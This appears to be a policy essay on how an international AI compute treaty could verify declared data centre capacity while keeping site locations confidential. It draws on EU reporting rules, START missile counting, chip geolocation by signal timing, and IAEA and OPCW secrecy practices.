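The confidentiality rule became controversial in 2026. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope both proposed an article classifying all information on individual data centers as confidential, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. A senior Commission official wrote in an email that the Commission had so far refused every request for access, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of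 the European Parliament asked the Commission in May to delete the rule.

The rule also fits poorly with the directive, which requires operators to publish much of the same information about their own sites. The industry association EUDCA considers the two approaches hard to reconcile and says each member state has to choose between them. A company's website might therefore give an attacker figures that the Commission must keep secret.

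The companies in this dispute cited commercial interests, and their critics cited the environment. Neither side seems to have considered drone attacks. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the data on each site became public. The same argument would apply to a treaty, where secrecy might lead to more complete declarations. The EU's experience is weak evidence for this, since most operators failed to report even though the Commission had promised them confidentiality. The Commission also considered only 80% of the data it did receive accurate and reliable.

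The Commission is now loosening the confidentiality rule slightly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), circulated as a draft in March 2026, would amend the confidentiality clause so that each data centre could have a public sustainability label. It would also drop the data traffic figures, which some operators had found difficult to report. The Commission formally proposed the labelling scheme on 21 September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027 if the Parliament and the Council do not object within a two-month scrutiny period. An energy-efficiency grade has almost no value for targeting, but a full set of labels could serve as a partial list of sites.

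### One number for a whole country

The EU scheme withholds site data from the public but not from the regulator. A treaty could go further and have each state declare only a national total, even to the inspectorate. Governments have published national totals under earlier arms control agreements, including New START. The example state would declare only its total of 3,440,000 H100-equivalents.

An attacker would learn very little from the declaration about where to strike. He could still find the large sites by satellite, but the declaration would not help him rank them, identify their users or locate the 24 small ones.

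Inspectors would have almost as little to work with, because they would have no address to visit or entry to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: confirming that the use of known AI data centers is accounted for, and confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. With only a national total, verifiers wouldn't know which data centers the state had acknowledged, so they couldn't separate the known from the hidden.

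If foreign analysts asked about a suspicious building in the example state, the government could answer that the declared total already included it. The analysts could disprove this only by finding more capacity in the whole country than the government had declared.

A national total might not expose a government that leaves out 10% of its compute. If the government had 3,440,000 H100-equivalents and declared 3,096,000, it would be leaving out 344,000. The 16 large and medium sites, which are hard to hide, hold 3.2 million. If analysts found all 16 and measured them perfectly, their count would exceed the declared figure by about 3%. The government could blame the difference on errors in reading satellite images, and it might be hard to disprove that explanation.

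Whistleblowers would also be less useful, because an engineer at a secret cluster would not know whether the national total included his employer's chips. Only the few officials who had added up the figures could report a false total. This would weaken programs to encourage and protect whistleblowers, which Baker and colleagues count among the methods that need the least new technology.

### Checking a total against chip sales

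The best independent check on a national total is to compare it with production and trade records. A country's stock of AI chips at the end of a year should equal its stock at the start, plus the chips it made or imported, minus those it exported or destroyed. Inspectors could get production and sales figures from the few companies that make AI chips, and import and export figures from customs data. They would need access to company records, but not to data centres.

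A sales record shows only who bought a chip, and the buyer may have moved or resold it. Scher and colleagues' estimate of chip smuggling into China suggests how large the resulting error could be. Its low and high ends differ by 900,000 H100s, or 26% of the example state's stock. An error of 10% would be a good result when estimating the stock of a country with strong reasons to buy chips secretly.

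In the example state, even that 10% error would leave room for 344,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, enough to fill more than three medium sites or 34 small ones. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, those chips could complete the largest permitted training run in about 49 minutes. The problem would also grow over time. If the country's stock doubled and the error stayed at 10%, the country could hide twice as many chips, while the number needed for a forbidden training run would stay the same or fall as algorithms improved.

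Inspectors could tighten the estimate by tracing a random sample of chips. They would draw serial numbers from the makers' sales records and ask the government to account for each chip by showing it, documenting its export or producing a record that inspectors watched its destruction. Suppose the example state bought all its chips openly, declared 3,096,000 of them and falsely claimed to have scrapped the other 344,000. Each draw would have a 10% chance of picking one of those 344,000, so the chance that 44 draws would all miss them is 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or about 1%.

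Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller lie. If the state had falsely written off only the 10,000 chips of one small site, which is 0.29% of the stock, inspectors would need about 1,600 draws to have a 99% chance of picking at least one of those chips.

Tracing could also expose the sites that a total is meant to protect. If inspectors visited 44 chips where they were installed, about 41 of the visits would be to large or medium sites, which a capable attacker can find anyway. With 1,600 visits, inspectors would have a 99% chance of catching the false write-off, but also a 99% chance of visiting any given small site, so they would probably learn the locations of all 24 small sites.

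The government could avoid this by removing the selected chips from their servers and taking them to a neutral warehouse. Inspectors checking only a total would not need to see where a chip had been running. They would need to be sure its serial number was genuine, since otherwise the state could relabel an old chip and present it in place of one it had sold. Tracing would also miss chips that their makers never recorded under that country, including most smuggled chips.

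### Checking a total against power use

Electricity use can reveal chips that no seller recorded. At 700 watts each, the example state's 3.44 million H100s would draw about 2.4 gigawatts, plus cooling and other losses that vary by building. Data centers above 10 megawatts that reported to the EU used 1.21 times as much energy as their computing equipment, and the average for all sizes was 1.36. At those ratios, the chips would need 2.9 or 3.3 gigawatts. These figures differ by 12%, so uncertainty about cooling and other losses could by itself hide the missing 344,000 chips.

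Inspectors cannot convert gigawatts into H100-equivalents unless they know which chips are in use, because a newer chip may have several times the computing capacity of an H100 without using several times the power. National statistics also combine AI data centers with those that run websites and office software. The EU's published energy totals would have this problem, because operators do not report which machines are for AI.

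Power data are better at setting an upper limit. If a country's grid could supply at most 3 gigawatts to data centers of all kinds, and none of them generated its own power, the country could not be running 10 million H100s. A verifier could use such a limit to rule out a very large hidden stock of chips. But the power used by a few hundred thousand chips could not be distinguished from that of other users, and switched-off chips would not show up.

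### What successive totals reveal

Totals can also reveal more than their publishers intend. In the EU's first round, Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting data center, so each national total was that site's data. Malta's published figures show that its data center had 0.64 megawatts of computing equipment and used 7.95 gigawatt-hours. The rule requiring at least three data centers applies only to averages by type and size.

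Luxembourg had two reporting data centers, with a combined 11.2 megawatts. The size table lists one between 1 and 2 megawatts and the other above 10. The larger site must therefore have between 10 and 10.2 megawatts, and the smaller between 1 and 1.2. The operator of either could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly.

Larger countries reveal similar information when they publish totals repeatedly. If the example state's total rises from 3,440,000 to 3,540,000 in a year when one known site opened and nothing else changed, the new site has 100,000 H100-equivalents. An attacker who already had the address from a press release would then know how valuable a target it is. An attacker could also use the totals to assess the damage from a strike. If the next total fell by 100,000 after a drone strike on a medium site, the attacker would learn that the chips had been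 destroyed and that a second strike was unnecessary.

An observer can subtract one national total from the next to find the net change in capacity. If only one site has changed, the difference reveals that site's change. If several sites have opened, closed or replaced their chips, the observer must estimate each one's share from satellite images and company announcements. Annual totals are therefore safer than quarterly ones, because more sites are likely to change between reports, but they give slower warning of a violation. A state could also avoid announcing the capacities of individual sites elsewhere, though companies that need investors and customers may not cooperate.

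Daley warns that repeated aggregate reports could reveal a different secret, the schedule of a laboratory's experiments, but the mechanism is the same. A figure that is harmless on its own becomes informative when someone compares it with earlier figures and other data. Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, which means designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated, technically and institutionally, from everything else it picks up. The state under inspection should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

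Daley wants the agreement's technical body to specify what each monitoring method can reveal beyond the claim it is meant to verify. The body would test whether someone could learn more than intended by repeating queries or combining the results with other data, and it would limit how long anyone keeps the records. For national totals, it could give analysts a mock series of declarations along with real satellite images and press reports, and see how many sites' capacities they could work out. If they worked out too many, the parties could publish less often or less precisely.

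Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether filterability can be achieved against a hostile state. The research he cites measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, which is far from covering a whole treaty. Safeguards also cannot control what intelligence services infer from their own sources. This is a serious limitation for totals, because the rise of 100,000 identifies a site only to an observer who already knows that it opened, and the inspectorate cannot control the press release about the opening.

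### Rounding and wide bands

The simplest defense is to publish less precise figures. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would not help the example state much, because its total would still rise from 3.4 to 3.5 million when a medium site opened. If it rounded to the nearest 500,000, the published figure would be 3.5 million before and after the opening, and would stay there through two more openings of the same size.

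A fourth opening would raise the true total from 3.74 to 3.84 million and the published figure to 4 million. An observer who had followed the construction would know that the total had just passed 3.75 million. If he estimated the new site at 100,000, he could place the total between 3.75 and 3.85 million, a range one fifth as wide as the band. A rounded figure therefore reveals much more in a year when it changes than in most years.

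Adding random noise has similar problems. If the state added the same secret number to every total, the differences between years would still be exact. If it picked a new number each time, an observer could average many reports to recover much of what the noise hid, at least while the true total changed slowly.

Imprecision weakens verification more directly. A published total of 3.5 million could mean anything from 3.25 to 3.75 million, so the example state could add 310,000 H100-equivalents without making its declaration false. A 10% error in the sales records might conceal another 344,000. In total, about 650,000 could go undetected, which is more than one of the state's large sites holds.

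Bands are also hard to add up. In the EU's first reporting round, Estonia gave ranges instead of exact figures for three data centers, so the consultants left them out of the analysis. If three sites each fall in the EU's category of 2 to 10 megawatts, their total could be anywhere from 6 to 30 megawatts.

Declaring a band instead of a precise figure hinders inspectors less if the agreement only caps each country's computing capacity. Inspectors then need to know whether the country is under the cap, and a band that ends exactly at the cap shows this as well as a precise figure would. With a cap of 4 million, the example state could declare "below 4 million" every year and reveal almost nothing about individual sites until it came close to the limit. Someone would still have to check that the declaration was true. Cryptography may eventually allow a state to prove it from sealed site records,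 but the proof would cover only the sites the state had recorded.

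## Declaring regions instead of coordinates: START's mobile missile areas and chip location checks

A state could also declare its total computing capacity in each of several regions. Like national totals, regional totals combine the capacity of many sites, but they give inspectors some idea of where to look. The nearest precedent is the treatment of truck-mounted missiles in START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. A missile on a truck survives an attack only if the attacker can't find it, so the treaty had to let each side count the other's trucks without letting it track them.

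### How START counted missiles that could move

START confined road-mobile missiles to areas of two sizes, according to the US Department of State's *START Treaty*. Each launcher, the truck that carries and fires a missile, was based in a restricted area of at most 5 square kilometers. A restricted area could hold no more than ten launchers, and its garages could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. The restricted area sat within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than Greece, which could contain only one base for road-mobile missiles.

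START protected launchers that had driven out of their bases. It did not keep the bases themselves secret from the other side, because the two governments exchanged the coordinates of their sites in confidence. A launcher on a routine trip could go anywhere in its deployment area, but it could leave that area only to relocate or to scatter with others in an operational dispersal. Relocations had to finish within 25 days, and no more than 15% of a country's road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be away from their restricted areas for relocation at one time.

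Each side could also ask the other to display launchers to its satellites. A request named restricted areas of a single base and could cover up to 10% of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers. Within 12 hours, the host had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The launchers stayed in view until 18 hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to photograph them. Each year, a side could make up to seven requests across road-mobile launchers, missile trains and bombers, and could pick the same base no more than twice.

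A display alone would not reveal a secret launcher in a forest. START therefore also allowed permanent monitoring of the factories that made missiles for mobile launchers, and each of these missiles carried a unique identifier. The treaty's limits applied to a missile from the moment it first left the factory.

The system could let launchers be counted and still hide because a launcher's position goes out of date much faster than a count does. If a satellite counts nine launchers in a restricted area at noon, the count remains useful for months, since new missiles come only from monitored factories. But a truck that leaves when the display ends and drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be 120 kilometers away three hours later. An attacker would have to search a circle of about 45,000 square kilometers, 9,000 times the size of the restricted area.

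The negotiators deliberately protected this uncertainty. START banned measures to hide weapons from satellites but exempted cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas. It also allowed exercises in which launchers scattered for up to 30 days, during which the other side could not inspect the base or request a display there. Afterwards, the other side could send inspectors to check that the launchers back at the base and those still away did not total more than the declared number.

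### The MX shelter plan

The United States had earlier designed a system that hid missiles in a more confined space. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts*, a plan for multiple protective shelters was in effect from 1979 to 1981. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles, with one missile in each cluster of 23 shelters. Time reported that the shelters would be about 6,000 feet apart, so that a warhead aimed at one would probably not destroy the next. To be certain of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have to fire at all 4,600 shelters.

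A huge transporter would carry the missile around the cluster and leave it in one shelter. The New York Review of Books described an early version in which a shield covering the missile would continue to all 23 shelters, so observers could not tell where the missile had stayed. The Air Force later added simulators, dummy loads that the transporter would deliver in the same way as real launchers.

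GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explained in 1981 how Soviet satellites could still count the missiles. Crews would assemble them in a separate area in plain view and bring them in on a dedicated road. A loaded transporter would weigh about 1.6 million pounds, so it could not take another route. Barriers would close off each cluster, and removing a barrier to deliver a missile would leave a visible trace. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and uncover two view ports in every shelter roof, so that the inside was visible to satellites.

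The additional features, including the barriers and view ports, would have cost about $1 billion. GAO doubted they were all necessary, because control over assembly and delivery should already prevent the Air Force from adding missiles unnoticed. Concealing the missiles' positions was technically harder. Engineers were still looking for ways to make a simulator in transit indistinguishable from a real launcher, and for equipment to find sensors that spies might plant near the shelters.

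The empty shelters also created a verification problem. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, considered what would happen if the Soviet Union copied the plan. The Soviet Union would then have thousands of spare shelters, with roads and crews, where it could hide extra missiles or quickly deploy stockpiled ones after renouncing a treaty. Other countries might not be able to detect the extra missiles once they were inside.

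### Why data centers are harder to hide

The candidate set is all the places where an observer thinks a site could still be after reading a declaration. For an MX missile, it would have been the 23 shelters in a cluster. For a START launcher on a routine trip, it was everywhere in the deployment area that the launcher could have reached since someone last saw it.

Each new piece of evidence can shorten an attacker's list of possible locations. A mobile launcher can make the list longer again by driving elsewhere, but a data center can't move. If an attacker has narrowed a data center's location to 20 buildings and then rules out five, he will still have at most 15 to consider next year. One careless photograph from inside the building may reveal which one it is for as long as the building stands.

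A state could try to copy the MX plan by building several halls and moving its chips among them. Moving 10,000 chips would mean moving 1,250 eight-chip servers, and the chips would sit idle until crews reconnected them. Each empty hall would have to draw about 7 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, and give off the same heat, or an observer could pick out the real one. The state could also quickly install undeclared chips in the spare halls, which would already be wired and cooled. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a similar problem with empty missile shelters.

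Ordinary data centers are cheaper decoys because they already exist. A site that needs 7 megawatts for its chips can resemble a commercial data center that runs websites and office software. A site that needs 350 megawatts, as a large one in the example state does, has few ordinary data centers nearby that it resembles.

### What a regional total gives away

Suppose the example state declares only a total for each of its five regions. Region 1 has one large site, two medium ones and five small ones, so its declared total is 750,000 H100-equivalents. Few places in the region have enough power lines for the large site, and satellite images can rule out the steelworks and other factories among them, so only one candidate soon remains. The two medium sites will probably not stay hidden much longer.

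The small sites remain better hidden. Suppose 60 buildings in region 1 have enough power and floor space to hold 10,000 chips, and five of them do. An attacker choosing at random has a 1 in 12 chance of hitting an AI site. If satellite images of cooling equipment rule out 30 buildings, his chance rises to 1 in 6. If company records rule out another ten, it rises to 1 in 4. These improvements come from other sources, but he learned from the declaration that region 1 was worth searching.

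He could also subtract his estimates for the three bigger sites from the region's declared total. If those estimates add up to 700,000 H100-equivalents, the declaration implies that another 50,000 are somewhere else in the region. But a 10% error in his estimate for the large site would be 50,000 by itself, so he couldn't be sure that the small sites existed.

Verifiers face the same uncertainty. The government could leave out all five small sites and declare 700,000, and foreign analysts would see nothing wrong. It would be better to declare coordinates for the 16 large and medium sites and regional totals for the 24 small ones. Inspectors could then count the chips at the large and medium sites exactly, so errors in estimating those sites would no longer hide omissions elsewhere. An attacker would learn that region 1 has 50,000 H100-equivalents in small sites, which is of limited use without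 addresses.

The size of the regions matters too. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that confining missile-carrying ships to smaller areas would make them easier to count but would also let the Soviet navy concentrate its search. With data centers, the effect depends on how evenly the sites are spread. If the state split region 1 in half, and each half had 30 of the 60 possible buildings and two or three of the small sites, an attacker's odds would hardly change. If all five small sites were in the northern half, separate declarations for the halves would cut the attacker's list from 60 buildings to 30.

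Using smaller regions also means that more of them will have a declared total of zero. These are the easiest to verify, because finding a single AI site there proves a violation without anyone having to add up the region's capacity. A government planning to cheat would therefore put its hidden sites in regions where it had declared some capacity, and analysts could concentrate on those.

Hiding among decoys is less effective against cheap weapons. The MX plan relied on the Soviet Union having a limited number of warheads, since using 23 to destroy one missile was a poor trade. An attacker with hundreds of long-range drones might be willing to strike all 15 or 20 remaining candidates. Most of those buildings would belong to people with no part in the AI program, so a state that hides its AI sites among ordinary data centers shifts some of the danger to the owners and staff of those data centers.

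### Checking the region by timing signals

A chip can help to prove which region it is in without reporting its coordinates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and the chip has to reply. In practice the challenge would be a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is unpredictable, nobody could prepare the reply in advance.

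The server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond traveling each way, so the chip is no more than about 100 kilometers away:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Congestion, detours and the chip's computing time delay the reply, which enlarges the circle but can't make a distant chip look close. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber, so if a state might build a radio link, the circle for a 1-millisecond reply needs a radius of about 150 kilometers.

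A START deployment area would make a convenient region for this check. A circle of 125,000 square kilometers has a radius of about 200 kilometers. A signal in fiber takes about 2 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so a chip that responds to a landmark at the center within that time must be inside the circle. Some chips inside the circle would still fail. A chip 150 kilometers from the center whose cable takes a 240-kilometer route would need at least 2.4 milliseconds to respond, so the verifier would need another landmark closer to it.

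With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for where they overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes that cloud customers use this method to test where their rented chips are. Network equipment gives timing messages low priority and may send them by indirect routes, which makes the circles larger. But the method can be precise under good conditions. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier work that located machines on the internet to within a few hundred meters.

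That is too precise for a state that wants to declare only a region, because the verifier might learn the site's address. One remedy is to delay the replies, since delay can only enlarge the circle. The operator could hold back every reply so that it reached the landmark after 1.9 milliseconds. The verifier would then know that the chip was within 190 kilometers, but would learn nothing more from the timing. Network addresses and routes can also reveal a site's location, so all the sites in a region would have to send their replies through a shared gateway.

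### How a state could cheat the timing check

A relay near the landmark can pass the question to a distant chip, but it has to wait for the answer, so the reply can't arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The relay may still fool a verifier who estimates distances from typical internet speeds. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that someone could use private fiber and fast connections to make a chip appear to be elsewhere, and that anyone who takes control of a landmark can falsify its measurements. In a treaty, each side might want to run some of the landmarks itself.

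Key theft is more serious. The test actually locates a chip's secret key, so if someone extracts the key, a small computer near the landmark can answer for the chip while the chip works elsewhere. Smugglers may lack the skill to extract keys, but a government has laboratories, plenty of time and legal possession of the chips. Inspectors would occasionally have to examine chips from the declared sites for tampering.

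Even if no one has tampered with the hardware, the check proves only a minimum. If 50,000 different chips in region 1 respond in time, then at least 50,000 chips are there, but others may not be responding. A treaty that limits AI usually needs to establish a maximum, so that a region has no more chips than its government declared. Verifiers could get closer to this with the makers' sales records, which would let them check every chip sold to the country. They would still miss chips that were smuggled in or built without the feature. Avellar and Grunewald also note that chips can't respond during shipping or storage, because they have to be running and connected to a network.

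### The current state of location features and US law

The technology is at an early stage. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on location checks based on signal delays between chips and its own servers. The feature will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

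The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some way to check whether advanced AI chips have ended up in prohibited countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

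In mid-November, senators were considering including the bill in the annual defense act. Even if it passes, it might not lead to signal timing, because, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

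The American bill also differs in purpose from a regional declaration. It is meant to show the United States whether its exported chips have been diverted, so its drafters have little reason to limit how precisely a chip abroad reveals its position. A government that relied on Nvidia's servers for treaty verification would be giving an American company a record of when the government's chips responded and how far from the servers they could have been. Chips from other makers, such as Huawei, would need a compatible feature before China could offer the same proof for them.

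Avellar and Grunewald propose a slower check that needs no network. Chips would be selected at random, as in the tracing that could test a national total, but owners would have to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Operators already have routines for removing chips because they replace some that fail each year, about 0.45% in one fleet of 1,056. But an owner could fly a chip in from another part of the country within two days, so a test of a region would need a deadline of a few hours and a collection point in the region itself.

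### Naming the site on arrival

A regional declaration can also include a right to visit individual sites. The state would give each small site a code and declare its region and capacity, but not its address. An entry might read "site 1-4, region 1, 10,000 H100-equivalents". Inspectors would announce only the region in advance. Once there, they would name a code, and their hosts would have to take them to that site immediately. No foreign office would need a full list of addresses in advance.

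The short notice limits what the hosts can hide. Driving across a region as large as a START deployment area might take six hours. To remove 10,000 chips in that time, the hosts would have to take out more than 200 eight-chip servers an hour and truck them away unnoticed. They could more easily delete records or shut down a forbidden training run before the inspectors arrived.

The hosts could also take the inspectors to the wrong building. If site 1-4 actually holds 30,000 chips, the hosts might drive them to site 1-5, which has 10,000, and call it 1-4. Inspectors could catch this by comparing serial numbers when they later asked for 1-5, or by asking for both sites on the same day. These precautions would be less important if the state had recorded all the addresses beforehand in a form it could not change.

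Inspectors can't confirm that declared chips are present by checking serial-number labels alone. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with the makers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing machines. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and that the labels show no signs of tampering. They suggest that a powered-on chip could also confirm its identity with its secret key.

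The codes also help reveal undeclared sites. If analysts find a suspicious building in region 1, the government can identify it as site 1-4 and let inspectors confirm this. But the government has only five codes for small sites in that region. Once it has assigned all five to buildings, it can't claim that a sixth is declared, as it could have under a national total.

A rival could abuse this right by asking about every data center in the region until it had found all five AI sites, so the agreement would have to limit the number of questions. START's limits would be too high because data centers cannot move. Under START, seven requests in a year, each covering 10% of the launchers, could expose up to 70% of the road-mobile force, which was tolerable because the launchers could drive away afterwards.

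Ordinary inspections also gradually reveal where the sites are. If inspectors visit eight of the 24 small sites each year, chosen at random, they have a one in three chance of visiting a site with a false entry in any given year, and about a 70% chance of visiting it at least once in three years. By then they will also have learned the locations of about 70% of the small sites, or 17 of the 24. For sites that can't move, the chance of catching a single false entry equals the expected share of sites whose locations the inspectors have learned. The remaining protection then depends on what inspectors may write down and who may read it.

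## Telling only the inspectorate: IAEA and OPCW confidentiality rules

A state that lets inspectors visit its AI sites has to trust them and their employer to keep the locations secret. Two international inspectorates already hold similarly sensitive details. The IAEA has descriptions of civilian nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban that took effect in 1997, has declarations about chemical plants and military stockpiles. Both have strict secrecy rules, but the OPCW shares states' declarations with its other members, while the IAEA generally does not.

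### What states tell the IAEA

States with civilian nuclear programs report their nuclear material to the IAEA, and many have accepted an Additional Protocol that requires them to report much more. The model text, reprinted in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building, including its use. States also report where they do related research and their plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates each May.

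A state has to give the IAEA the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each of its uranium mines, but it can report their current production as a national total unless the agency asks about a particular mine. An AI agreement could likewise let states routinely report current activity as a national total and give figures for individual sites only on request.

Under the protocol, the agency must not verify all this information mechanically. Inspectors select places to visit and normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. If a declaration contains an inconsistency, they usually give the state a chance to explain it before asking for access.

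The IAEA may not publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to any state, organization or person. However, it may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to employees who need it for their work, but only as far as safeguards require. Iran's ambassador listed further protections in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Employees must keep secrets even after they leave the agency. A state can have a document classified as confidential, and the agency can't declassify it without the state's consent. Iran can also keep especially sensitive design information in the country, where inspectors may read it without taking a copy.

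These rules mainly protect information about what happens inside a plant. According to the same letter, Iran's arrangements with the IAEA allow the agency to publish a list of the Iranian facilities that contain nuclear material. An AI inspectorate would have to make a promise that is harder to keep, because for small sites it would need to conceal that a building was an AI site.

### What the OPCW passes on

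The OPCW's rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* and from the OPCW's longer *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017), which sets three levels of classification.

| Level | Harm expected from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and inspection plans |
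| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Site plans, photographs, samples and customer lists |

The state that submits a declaration chooses which of the three levels applies, and nobody may lower the level without that state's written consent.

Even the highest level does not stop other governments from reading a declaration. The annex requires the OPCW, which has 193 members, to routinely give each state's initial and annual declarations to the other members so that they can check that the state is complying. The level determines how people must store, copy and transport a document. Governments that receive one must protect it accordingly and, if the OPCW asks, explain how they handle it. If an AI treaty copied these rules unchanged, the example state's 40 addresses could reach every government that joined.

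Access is much narrower inside the OPCW, where employees see only what their duties require. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read that state's confidential information. Files refer to facilities by code wherever possible. The organization records who opened a confidential file and when, and copying a Highly Protected document requires the consent of a second, senior employee.

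### Limits on what inspectors see

Both inspectorates also allow managed access, so the host may limit what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. Under the OPCW annex, a host can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors may not record irrelevant information they come across by accident. The Additional Protocol lets a state ask for similar arrangements to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help someone build nuclear weapons.

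At an AI data center, the host might switch off screens, cover customers' names and keep inspectors away from the backup generators. The inspectors could still count chips, check serial numbers and read the main power meter. If the host closed a room large enough for a cluster, it would have to show in some other way that no cluster was there, for example by letting inspectors measure the power and cooling supplied to the room. None of these measures would hide the building's location from the inspectors.

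### Leaks, hacks and accusations

Confidential IAEA reports reach journalists quickly. On 13 November 2026 the agency circulated one on Iran to its member states, and the Associated Press quoted it the same day in a story carried by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has complained about such leaks since at least 2005. In a 2021 letter, it blamed a website the agency uses to distribute reports, which it said more than 1,000 people from all member states could access. It also objected that the reports contained too much detail, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams and how facilities were built and run.

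Leaks like these come from governments and officials who were allowed to read the report, so better database security at the agency would not stop them. An AI inspectorate could keep such leaks from exposing sites by leaving addresses and site-level figures out of anything it sends to governments.

After Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, Iranian officials made a graver charge, that the agency was helping their enemies. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reports the government's claim that saboteurs used information exposed by earlier breaches. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, said that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its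 adversaries* (2026). Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the early release of reports to Western media intentional. The Iranian, Cuban and Russian states own these three outlets, respectively. The press leaks are well documented, but Iran has not publicly shown that an attacker used the agency's files to choose or find a target.

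The accusation affected inspections whether or not it was true. In July 2025 Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required its Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspections. In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where in Isfahan the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A state that expects an attack may stop declaring sites, and the inspectorate then can't check whether the state's declarations are complete.

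The OPCW has faced at least one serious attempted intrusion. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague that April, with equipment for breaking into the organization's wireless network from a parked car. Russia denied the accusation. Insiders have also leaked OPCW information. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. In February 2020 the OPCW said investigators had found that two former inspectors breached their confidentiality obligations. The dispute was about the organization's conclusions on Douma, and the leak did not reveal a secret site.

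Under the OPCW's policy, the director-general must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach. If there is enough evidence to proceed, he informs the Executive Council and can suspend a suspected employee. The state that complained gets the full report, and other members can ask for a version without the confidential details. The director-general can discipline employees found responsible and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organization itself isn't liable. A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions, handles disputes between the organization and a state, but its recommendations are not binding. Iran has asked the IAEA to consider a similar commission.

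An AI inspectorate could adopt this procedure to deter leaks, but investigating a leak can't make the address secret again. The state would then have to move the data center or defend it.

### An inspectorate for AI sites

If the example state gives its full list only to an international inspectorate, the inspectorate has every address, chip count and serial number. It can therefore check correctness as well as it could with a published register.

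To check that the list of declared sites is complete, the inspectorate needs outside leads, many of which will come from other countries' intelligence services. Their analysts can send the inspectorate the coordinates of a suspicious building to compare with the list.

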